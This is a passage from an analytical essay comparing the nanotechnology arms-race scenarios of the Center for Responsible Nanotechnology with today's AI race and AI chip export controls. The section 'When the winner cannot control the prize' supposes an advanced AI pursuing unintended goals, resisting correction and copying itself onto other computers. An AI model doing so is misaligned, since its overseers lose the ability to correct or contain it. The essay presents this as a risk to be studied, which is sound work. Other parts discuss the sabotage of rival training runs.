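The subjects ranged widely. Treder wrote about war and Tom Cowper about policing. Giulio Prisco discussed an open-source economy, and Damien Broderick asked why some cultures might take up the technology faster than others. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff wrote about the ethics of human enhancement, while J. Storrs Hall asked whether artificial intelligence was near a takeoff point. Chemistry, treaties and inspections do not appear in any of the eleven titles, although CRN's case depended on all three.

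The authors disagreed most seriously about whether existing institutions could cope. Freitas thought governments could adapt the way they regulate explosives, whereas Phoenix doubted that the rule of law would restrain whoever controlled the factories. Brin put his trust in citizens and officials watching each other. Prisco's subject, an open-source economy, was awkward for CRN because it depends on people sharing designs freely, and CRN wanted a central authority to approve each one. Vassar, whose essay was not in the first set, expected a company to protect its profits by releasing the technology slowly, which would have removed much of the urgency.

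These disagreements could have been useful if the Task Force had gone on to test the opposing views against each other. It does not appear to have published joint recommendations, and CRN turned to fiction instead.

### Thirty writers and one assumption

The scenario project began with a small workshop run by Cascio. IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (January 2007) reported that a dozen experts from four countries had taken part. By the end of that year CRN had approached more than 50 people on six continents as potential collaborators, though the working group's final list has 30 names, including Phoenix, Treder and Cascio.

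According to *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's introduction to the finished stories, participants met in "virtual workshops" over several months, using conference calls, online chat and shared documents. Their only guideline was that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022.

They produced eight stories, which CRN released in December 2007. Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site, reposted them. One opens with a dispute between Singapore and Malaysia over water, another with hobbyists building a printer that can make most of its own parts, and a third with a climate warming much faster than the models predicted.

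CRN stressed that the stories were not predictions. It wanted readers to compare them, because a policy that works well in one future may be dangerous in another. A government should therefore prefer responses that are "viable across multiple scenarios". This is a sensible way to plan when nobody can give reliable probabilities, provided that the stories differ in the ways that matter.

### "Secret Military Development"

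Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007) reproduces a scenario in which nobody sets out to start an arms race. In it, cheap 3D printers spread around the world, and in 2011 insurgents near Kandahar use them to make several hundred small flying bombs, most of which fail to explode. In 2014 terrorists use similar aircraft to spread influenza in four American cities, killing a few thousand people.

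Congress responds by requiring manufacturers to put monitoring software in their printers. The President asks experts what might come next and, after reading their report, orders a secret programme to develop molecular manufacturing. China's army has been running one since 2012, but the CIA fails to detect it.

The American programme succeeds in February 2017. After a year of cautious testing, it takes new military devices from design proposal to deployment in about six weeks, and its staff think they could do it in two. But the President fears a public that now associates fabrication with terrorism, and decides to reveal the technology only if the strategic gain is large enough. Meanwhile, the government uses it to scatter millions of tiny surveillance devices across the United States, many disguised as the radio tags on consumer goods.

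China succeeds in early 2020 and is more open about it. That August it disarms North Korea in six minutes, using thousands of small aircraft to destroy its missiles before they can launch. Five months later, hobbyists in Texas discover the American surveillance devices. The story ends in 2021 with the President facing impeachment and Americans asking why their government had kept the technology to itself while the country ran short of oil and China overtook it.

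The American lead lasts about three years. Even if a factory needed six weeks to copy itself, that would be enough time for 26 doublings, which would turn one factory into 67 million if power and materials allowed. But the United States gains almost nothing from its lead, because its government fears its own voters more than a rival it does not know about. Gubrud's reasoning implies that the country should have been far ahead, and CRN's papers had mostly assumed that whoever had a lead would use it.

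The story also stops early, at the point where two rivals have nanofactories and each knows about the other. It does not describe the confrontation that CRN considered so unstable.

### "Presidential Commission"

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis* is written as an official report dated 14 August 2019. In it, the United States is in a crisis over who will dominate nanomanufacturing. The commissioners identify three causes and reject every explanation that blames only one group.

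Private inventors are one of them. Free design software called Nanoengineer reaches thousands of schools, and the students who learn it go on to use home fabricators. In 2015 the company Zyvex sells them an early nanomanufacturing system, bypassing the large manufacturers. (Nanoengineer was a real program by a company called Nanorex, and Phoenix sat on its scientific advisory board.)

Russia is another. It talks openly about military uses and deploys a network of tiny sensors on the Chechen border. The Pentagon concludes that Russia is ahead. In 2015 the CIA reports that the Russian programme is achieving little and is mostly propaganda. This contradicts both the Pentagon and the conventional wisdom, and many observers think the agency has become too cautious since the Iraq war. By 2019 the CIA appears to have been right.

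The commissioners criticize American policy most. In 2012 an article in a medical journal attributes 5,200 deaths to nanoparticles from an antiviral treatment. Later research finds that careless use and rare sensitivities caused the deaths, but by then the public has turned against anything called nanotechnology. Strict new rules follow, and federal support for innovative research almost disappears for five years. The commissioners all agree that this gap in support made every other problem worse.

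A new administration announces a "NanoManhattan Project" in 2018, but it may not be fully under way until 2020. The report ends with news that the Nanofactory Collaboration, now funded by billionaires, will make an announcement about a nanofactory the following month.

The government overestimates a foreign military programme and pays too little attention to a private group in its own country. Most of CRN's security papers treat the race as a contest between states, but an arms treaty between Washington and Moscow would not have covered the private group that wins in this story. Like the other story, this one ends before anyone has to decide what to do with a working machine.

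### Testing CRN's rule on its own stories

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenario *Negative Drivers* is a useful contrast because it has no arms race. A pandemic kills about a tenth of the population in both China and the United States, and world trade collapses. The Gates Foundation offers $25 billion for molecular research, and Congress adds $50 billion. The public programme they fund produces solar roofs, a vaccine and, in 2016, a nanofactory the size of a shipping container. The next table applies CRN's rule to three possible policies.

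| Policy | "Secret Military Development" | "Presidential Commission" | "Negative Drivers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict what home machines can make | Drives community workshops underground and leaves both armies untouched | Mostly fails and encourages defiance | Owners add self-copying to older factories, with no reported harm |
| Start a large national programme | Gives the United States a lead it barely uses | Comes too late | Ends the crisis |
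| Make government programmes public | Would have given both countries warning | Might have settled the argument about Russia | Already happens |

Openness about government programmes does best and the restrictions do worst. The poor result for restrictions is awkward for CRN, since its own plan depended on a machine locked to stop owners from altering it. Yet the narrator of "Negative Drivers" treats it as good news when owners modify their factories to make more factories.

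A policy's success in these stories is only weak evidence that it would work, because the writers decided what would happen. In "Presidential Commission", politicians ignore warnings from small organisations and then regulate nanofactories as if they were powders, both of which CRN had been complaining about for years. A story can show that such mistakes are possible, and perhaps make them easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that they are likely.

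The more serious flaw is that every workshop began from the 2022 guideline, even the one that produced the story "A Goal Postponed". The scenarios therefore can't be used to test what a policy would cost if nanofactories took fifty years or never came. One more story could have covered that future, which is closer to what happened and makes a large emergency programme look much less attractive.

### How the details have aged

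The stories were more accurate about nearby technology. Home 3D printers became cheap, and small, improvised aircraft became weapons. In January 2018 attackers sent thirteen home-made drones against Russian bases in Syria, and Russia and Ukraine have since built small drones by the million. The fictional law on printer software has a real counterpart in a 2026 New York law, although that one is about guns and applies in only one state.

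The writers expected 3D printers to lead to nanofactories through shared software and a generation of enthusiastic users. Millions of printers have since been made, but nobody has built a fabricator. Printers work by melting plastic or fusing powder, which doesn't help their owners find reliable reactions for placing molecules. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a real group that is about to succeed in 2019 in the story, now describes its goal of building a nanofactory in the past tense.

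The American government spent billions of dollars on Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, which partly supports the idea that a disaster can release huge sums for new technology. But researchers had already been working on those vaccine methods for years. In "Negative Drivers", funding from Congress produces a nanofactory in four years from a much less advanced starting point.

In his article on military uses, Phoenix had given a good reason to distrust such details. Soon after scientists discovered X-rays and radium in the 1890s, writers imagined X-ray "death rays" while doctors used radium against cancer. Decades later, X-rays were a routine medical tool and radioactivity was the basis of nuclear weapons. He expected the uses of molecular manufacturing to be at least as hard to predict.

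### What official bodies did

CRN's best chance of an official study came in its first year. The American nanotechnology bill of 2003 included a one-time feasibility study of molecular manufacturing, but Congress removed it shortly before passing the bill. The National Research Council was later given a narrower question about self-assembly. Pearl Chin, a materials scientist and investment adviser, criticised the removal of the study in the newsletter by Rawstern and colleagues that reprinted CRN's blog post. She argued that neither Drexler nor Smalley could know whether molecular manufacturing was feasible without research, and that the work would probably move to a country such as China. She also wanted more scrutiny of the non-profit organisations that had taken sides, including their founders' qualifications and sources of money. She named none, but it was fair to ask the same of CRN.

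Legislators from NATO countries came closer to CRN's position in 2005. A report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology*, called for urgent studies of military nanotechnology. It singled out molecular nanotechnology, which "would present extremely grave consequences if its feasibility is confirmed". The report's author also hoped that tiny sensors would help inspectors enforce the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The assembly can only advise governments, and no government is known to have commissioned the thirty studies or based a policy on the eight scenarios.

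## How the nanofactory race compares with the AI race

Governments took little interest in CRN's arguments about nanofactories, but very similar arguments are now common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Many analysts expect the first country with a sufficiently advanced AI system to gain a decisive lead, and worry that its rivals will cut corners to keep up or attack to stop it. There is little sign that AI strategists took these ideas from CRN, although some of the people involved knew each other's work.

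### Gubrud's second route to an arms race

Gubrud connected the two races before CRN existed. His 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He used it for "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could learn, reason with general knowledge and replace a person in almost any industrial or military job. These systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

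Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited the Cold War arms race. However much they feared the enemy, engineers and factory workers got tired, made mistakes and went home at night, and some resisted the whole enterprise. AGI would remove these limits. A military economy that needed no people could also copy itself, since machines able to run every mine and factory could build more of them. He concluded that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers proved unworkable.

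His conclusion is weaker because, as he admitted, ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers. Suppose an automated economy doubled every year. By the late-start formula, a country that began a month early would be only 6% ahead, and its rivals would have plenty of time to respond. The danger would have to come mainly from how fast AGI could invent new weapons, which Gubrud's argument about lost generations of factories does not cover.

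### Two chapters in one book

Bostrom, a member of CRN's Task Force, helped bring the two subjects together in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he edited with Cirkovic. The book contains a chapter on nanotechnology by Phoenix and Treder and one on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for years. Phoenix and Treder treated AI mainly as something nanofactories would make possible. They called it "a likely consequence of nano-built computers" and referred readers to Yudkowsky for the risk of giving it badly chosen goals. In a conference abstract, they also listed "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky's chapter cites Drexler but nothing by CRN.

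Phoenix and Treder thought it plausible that "even a few months' advantage could be decisive" in a nanofactory race. Gubrud expected no country to get clearly ahead, but they were not convinced. They also argued that if every leading country would attack its rivals, a country that develops nanofactories and has not been attacked can conclude that it is first, and should attack immediately because its lead will not last.

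The argument is fragile because a rival may be ahead and hold back, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. A country that has been left alone therefore cannot be sure that it is first. Phoenix and Treder asked for careful scrutiny of the case for instability, because people who wrongly believed it might make "unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption".

Yudkowsky's chapter describes a similar advantage, which he called a first-mover effect. The future would depend mostly on whichever AI first passed some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. If each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the process ends after about 1,700 improvements, but if each leads to 1.0006, it can continue indefinitely. A self-copying nanofactory produces more factories of the same quality, whereas a self-improving AI might get better at making the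 next improvement.

Gubrud and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technology should come first. Gubrud thought that if assemblers came before advanced AI, the world might have more time to get used to machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky preferred to solve safe AI first, because a safe AI could help control nanotechnology, while powerful nanocomputers would make AI easier to build without making it safer. So far AI is ahead, since it has advanced enormously and nobody has built a fabricator.

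Yudkowsky returned to nanotechnology in a 2008 essay, *Total Nano Domination*, which mentions Drexler and Freitas but not CRN. He asked why no country had used computers to take over the world, even though people routinely use computers to design better computers. He answered that everybody depends on suppliers. A company with better software still has to buy chips and electricity, so most of the gains spread through the economy. A group whose nanofactory made its own parts and power could keep the gains and build on them privately.

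Unlike CRN, Yudkowsky doubted that nanofactories alone would produce a sudden winner. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 90%, so several countries could approach full self-copying at about the same time. The leader would still have to design and debug its weapons, and its rivals would still have nuclear missiles. He was much more worried about a world that had automated research as well as production. If computers ran simulated human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, a fifty-minute lead would amount to almost a year of thinking.

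That distinction matters more for AI than anything in CRN's chapter. CRN was mostly concerned with who could make things fastest, while Yudkowsky attributed instability to differences in how fast each side could invent them. Phoenix's 2014 interview with GiveWell was a later point of contact, but by then researchers had published a formal model of an AI race, in a paper whose seven references include neither CRN nor Gubrud.

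### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. They assumed that the first advanced AI would be extremely powerful and that a careless team might cause a disaster. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams;
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ;
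- µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking;
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

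Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning safely is worth e more to it than watching a rival succeed. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

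s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team then chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table also applies the paper's formulas to three other cases with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
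|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here. If capability mattered twice as much (µ = 2), the 50% risk for two hostile, ignorant teams would disappear, because they would gain too little by cutting corners.

In an AI race, teams are more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to drop precautions to stay ahead. CRN's founders worried instead that nanofactory rivals who couldn't judge each other's strength would arm too much or attack too soon. Both concerns can be right, because one is about careless development and the other is about war. Inspections that make war less likely might therefore also lead laboratories to rush their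 work.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model leaves out attacks, second chances and the gradual release of weaker systems, and nobody in it can gain time by sabotaging a rival or signing a treaty. It also assumes a trade-off between safety and speed that is sometimes weaker in practice, since a company may lose customers if its AI behaves badly.

Later work on the AI race again included the risk of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, considers states racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that wants to win has to get past three dangers in turn: a war with rivals who fear its success, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power at home. If, purely for illustration, it had an 80% chance of getting past each, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%.

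Katzke and Futerman argued that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous. If ASI brings overwhelming power, a rival who understands this has a strong reason to attack before the ASI project is finished. They allowed three exceptions: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival still thinks it can win. They thought secrecy was probably impossible because an ASI project would have to be large. CRN expected a nanofactory project to be tiny until its last weeks, so it could qualify for the secrecy exception much more easily.

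### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for states to live with this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to the summary in Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the proposal starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. States therefore have a reason to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected this threat to discourage everyone from trying, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War.

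The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physically damaging a data centre. A rival might act because it fears a state that controls a superintelligence, or because it fears that the state will lose control of one.

CRN started from almost the same premise but reached a different conclusion. Phoenix and Treder feared that a threatened country would strike first and start a war, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that fear of a strike would keep any country from getting far enough ahead to provoke one. This kind of deterrence needs a target that other countries can find and damage. A large data centre might be such a target, but CRN's nanofactory would not be, because there could be thousands of copies elsewhere by the time anyone found it.

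Even with AI, it is hard to know when to act. A rival may attack too early and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, or wait until it is too late. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, since a missile launch is hard to mistake for routine business. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who examined what would have to change for the plan to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, who studied the risks of preventive attack.

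Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reviewed the MAIM proposal for RAND and called its threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since a bid for dominance through ASI could count as an act of war. It also points out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so MAIM would require little new work from them.

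That reply shows that states could prepare sabotage, which few people doubt, but using sabotage to enforce a rule is much harder. Somebody would have to decide which AI research a government may treat as an act of war, and a company training a better commercial assistant may use the same chips and buildings as a project seeking military dominance. CRN had run into this problem with nanofactories, because the same machine would make household goods and weapons.

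*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more limited case for deterrence. Sabotage would probably only delay AI, but a delay could be useful if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed close. Suppose a project needs twelve months of uninterrupted work, and attacks halt it for one month in every three. It would take eighteen months, and the extra six might be enough for safety research or negotiation. But builders might learn to protect themselves. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states would be left with threats of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

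In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This is closer to what Gubrud wanted for nanotechnology, and it has the same weakness, which is that rivals have to trust each other most when one of them seems about to win.

### Are states behaving like racers?

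Many people who influence policy talk as if there were an AI race. According to an article in Lawfare, the head of an American technology trade group defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "important in the race against China". A lobbyist and some advertisements made much the same argument. The people using this language had an obvious interest in lighter regulation, so their talk of a race is poor evidence of what governments intend.

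The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which makes sense if it wants to keep a lead. But private companies run the best-known AI projects and sell access to their models around the world, often in countries that might become rivals. Some Chinese companies let anyone download their models. A state that expected the winner to take everything within months would probably keep more of this secret. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a foreign training run to prevent superintelligence.

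The *Lawfare* article argues that "race" is the wrong word because AI competition has no finish line. This describes the present well. Companies release a better model, their competitors catch up or overtake them, and the contest continues. The description would no longer fit if some threshold, such as fully automated AI research, let the leader pull away for good. Nobody can rule that out from the competition so far, because no one has yet crossed such a threshold.

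Belief in the threshold can cause trouble even if the threshold doesn't exist. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warned that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would seriously endanger American security. They wanted the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead, so that it could "ride out" a rival's success. The idea came from the Cold War, when steps that let each side survive an attack gave both less reason to strike first.

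Phoenix and Treder also wanted stronger defences, and suggested an open research organisation to develop them and give them to everybody. But a resilience plan works only if a country that finishes the race late can recover. If nanofactories copy themselves twice a day, that country might not have time. The rivals of an AI leader that depends on scarce chips would probably have longer.

### Copies that need chips

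An AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, but running each copy requires chips and electricity. A company with enough chips for 100,000 copies could go from one to 100,000 within a day. A single nanofactory would need eight and a half days to pass that number if it and its copies each made another every twelve hours. But the company would have to wait for more chips before it could run more copies, while the nanofactories could keep multiplying until they ran short of power or feedstock.

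Chips come from enormous plants that take years to build and rely on suppliers in many countries. AI therefore lacks the feature that most worried Gubrud and CRN, a machine that can make all of its own hardware or, in Yudkowsky's terms, has swallowed its supply chain.

Software can improve much faster. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, although people still assigned much of the work. If this doubled what the same chips could do every six months, a rival six months behind would be at a 2 to 1 disadvantage. If it doubled every month, the disadvantage would be 64 to 1. Faster programming does not speed up research by the same amount, however, because experiments also take chips and time.

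This progress affects a limit that Phoenix and Treder described in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. They wrote that software would probably take most of the effort in developing "smart" weapons, since copying a motor into a design is much easier than controlling it in a real robot. A country with nanofactories might therefore have to wait for its programmers. AI shortens that wait but doesn't speed up manufacturing to a comparable degree. In the AI race, countries could produce designs faster than in the race CRN described, but weapons much more slowly.

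### Large buildings and hidden abilities

In visibility, the AI race is much closer to the nuclear race than to the nanofactory race CRN feared. Phoenix and Treder thought someone could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum, and even Phoenix's tabletop model would draw only about 200 kilowatts. The largest AI data centres can use a gigawatt, as much as 5,000 of those tabletop machines, and need power lines, cooling equipment and warehouses full of chips. A foreign government can photograph them from orbit and track equipment orders.

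What happens inside an AI data center is harder to see than the building itself. It could be serving customers or training a model with dangerous new abilities, and a company may test a model privately for months before releasing it. Better software can also make old chips more useful without changing anything a satellite could detect. Spies inside the company could learn more than satellite images show, but they might misjudge what they find, since even the developers do not always know what a new model can do.

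### A lead that can be stolen or overtaken

A lead in AI is easier to lose because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, are stored in a file that is easy to copy. A thief who steals them gets the result of an expensive training run without having to repeat it, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A stolen nanofactory would help a rival even more, since it could make its own successors, while the AI thief would still need chips.

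RAND researchers considered several futures and found that countries that lose the race to a powerful AI system could still pull ahead later if they had modest advantages in resilience and risk management. Their argument is strongest where AI accidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets, because the first country to use a system widely might then suffer most from its faults.

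This would be much less likely if the winner could quickly stop everyone else from continuing. CRN thought nanofactories might allow that by producing an overwhelming army. An AI leader would first have to turn its advantage into a way to disable rivals, perhaps through cyberattacks or new weapons designs. Factories, armies and nuclear missiles would slow it down. A lead in AI is therefore less likely than a working nanofactory to bring immediate domination, though it might eventually help its owner build a nanofactory.

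### The pressure to strike first

Gubrud's most convincing case for a first strike concerned armed machines packed closely together in the oceans and in orbit. AI research does not create that situation, because data centres do not threaten each other from a few metres away. A country can usually wait a day before attacking a data centre without losing the target.

In the AI race, as in CRN's nanofactory race, the pressure to attack a rival's project comes from what it might produce, but a government can choose milder methods. Hackers might spoil a training run without killing anyone, and the victim might not know who did it. This makes an attack less likely to start a war but more tempting to try. The victim could also blame an innocent country or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

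A successful attack would delay an AI project less than it would delay the first nanofactory. Destroying the only fabricator before it had copied itself could set a project back by years. An AI company can keep copies of its weights and code in several places and start again on other chips after an attack. A country that wanted to prevent ASI by force might have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give its rival more reason to retaliate.

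### When the winner cannot control the prize

A nanofactory of the kind CRN proposed follows its instructions. Its owner might use it for conquest or make a weapon that malfunctions, but the factory has no aims of its own.

An advanced AI might pursue goals its builders did not intend, resist correction and copy itself onto other computers. The safety variable in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model represents this danger. The first country to build such an AI may therefore be the first one harmed by it, whereas the winner of CRN's race gains a powerful tool that its rivals have reason to fear.

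The risk of losing control of its own AI gives a government a reason to slow down even if it does not trust its rivals. If it believes a rushed system has a 30% chance of escaping control, rushing is a bad way to protect itself unless a rival's victory would be nearly as bad or the rival is about to take the same risk. With nanofactories, a country that slowed down for safety would mostly have protected other people.

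But the same danger gives rivals another reason to interfere. A country might tolerate a neighbour's nanofactory because it trusts the neighbour not to attack, but that trust is not a reason to tolerate an uncontrolled AI, since the neighbour's good intentions would not stop the AI from spreading. Safety agreements between allies would therefore matter more for AI than they did in CRN's plans, which mostly aimed to keep dangerous machines away from people who wanted to misuse them.

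## How restricted nanofactories compare with controls on AI chips

An agreement about AI, even between allies, needs something that outsiders can check. Algorithms and training data are hard to check because anyone can copy them and keep the copy on a laptop. The chips that train and run large models are physical objects that few companies can make, so many researchers and governments have focused on them. Some of the controls they propose closely resemble CRN's restricted nanofactory, which would build only signed designs, report its location and stop working if it lost contact with a central controller.

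### Why AI governance turned to chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the usual argument for regulating compute, the processing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. They listed four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- it is detectable, because large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power;
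- it is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip;
- it is quantifiable, because people can measure, report and verify it;
- its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits.

A government that knows who has AI chips knows roughly who can build advanced AI. It can also influence which systems people build, and when, by deciding who gets more chips. American officials began acting on this reasoning in October 2022, when they restricted sales of AI chips to China.

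Chips differ in speed, so counting them takes some care. American export rules add up their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, has a TPP of about 15,800. Smaller projects are also harder to detect. A thousand H200s need about 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings.

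### What a chip could check or refuse

Export law applies mainly when a chip is sold. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its firmware, would report on the chip or limit its use afterwards.

The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing goes faster, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, since the network may just be busy.

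Usage reports would record how much work a chip had done, so a regulator could compare the total with what its owner had declared. A chip with an expiring licence would slow down or stop unless it received a new signed permit after a set time or amount of work. A smuggler could not renew the permit, so the licence would limit a smuggled chip even if nobody knew where it was.

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A limit on linking would let each chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group. The owner of many small groups could still run existing models but would find it hard to train a new frontier model.

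*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware that could do several of these jobs. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip and check its activity against a set of rules, while a secure enclosure protected the hardware from tampering. The rules would be open to inspection and could change, so governments could agree on a new limit without replacing the chips.

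*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build such guarantees, from firmware changes to new hardware. In one design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, so the owner cannot simply bypass it. The paper also considers retrofitting, which matters because companies have already installed millions of AI chips without such features.

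### Export law and smuggling in late 2026

American policy has gone back and forth. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider sales of certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse them. The rule caps shipments of each product at half the volume that its maker ships to American customers, and requires the buyer to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

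In November the department tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. They also need one if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between several buildings. The department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

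Enforcement has been much weaker than the rules. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

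Nobody at the hearing established how many chips had been smuggled. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called this the most important question and said Huang could not or would not answer it. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. An estimate that wide suggests that nobody has been counting chips after they are sold, though they may be easy to count in principle.

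The dispute is largely about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on the *New York Times*, says Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of it. Three weeks earlier, the United States had blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

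In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would help with smuggling, but it would not expose a Chinese developer who rents chips in Malaysia, or a shell company whose chips are exactly where its paperwork says.

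### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require some way of detecting diverted chips. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this could mean periodic visits by inspectors, with no change to the chip. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. This is a good objection, but random visits would largely meet it.

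The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025, however, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Huang described it in a statement as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, which makes it difficult to argue that location tracking is infeasible.

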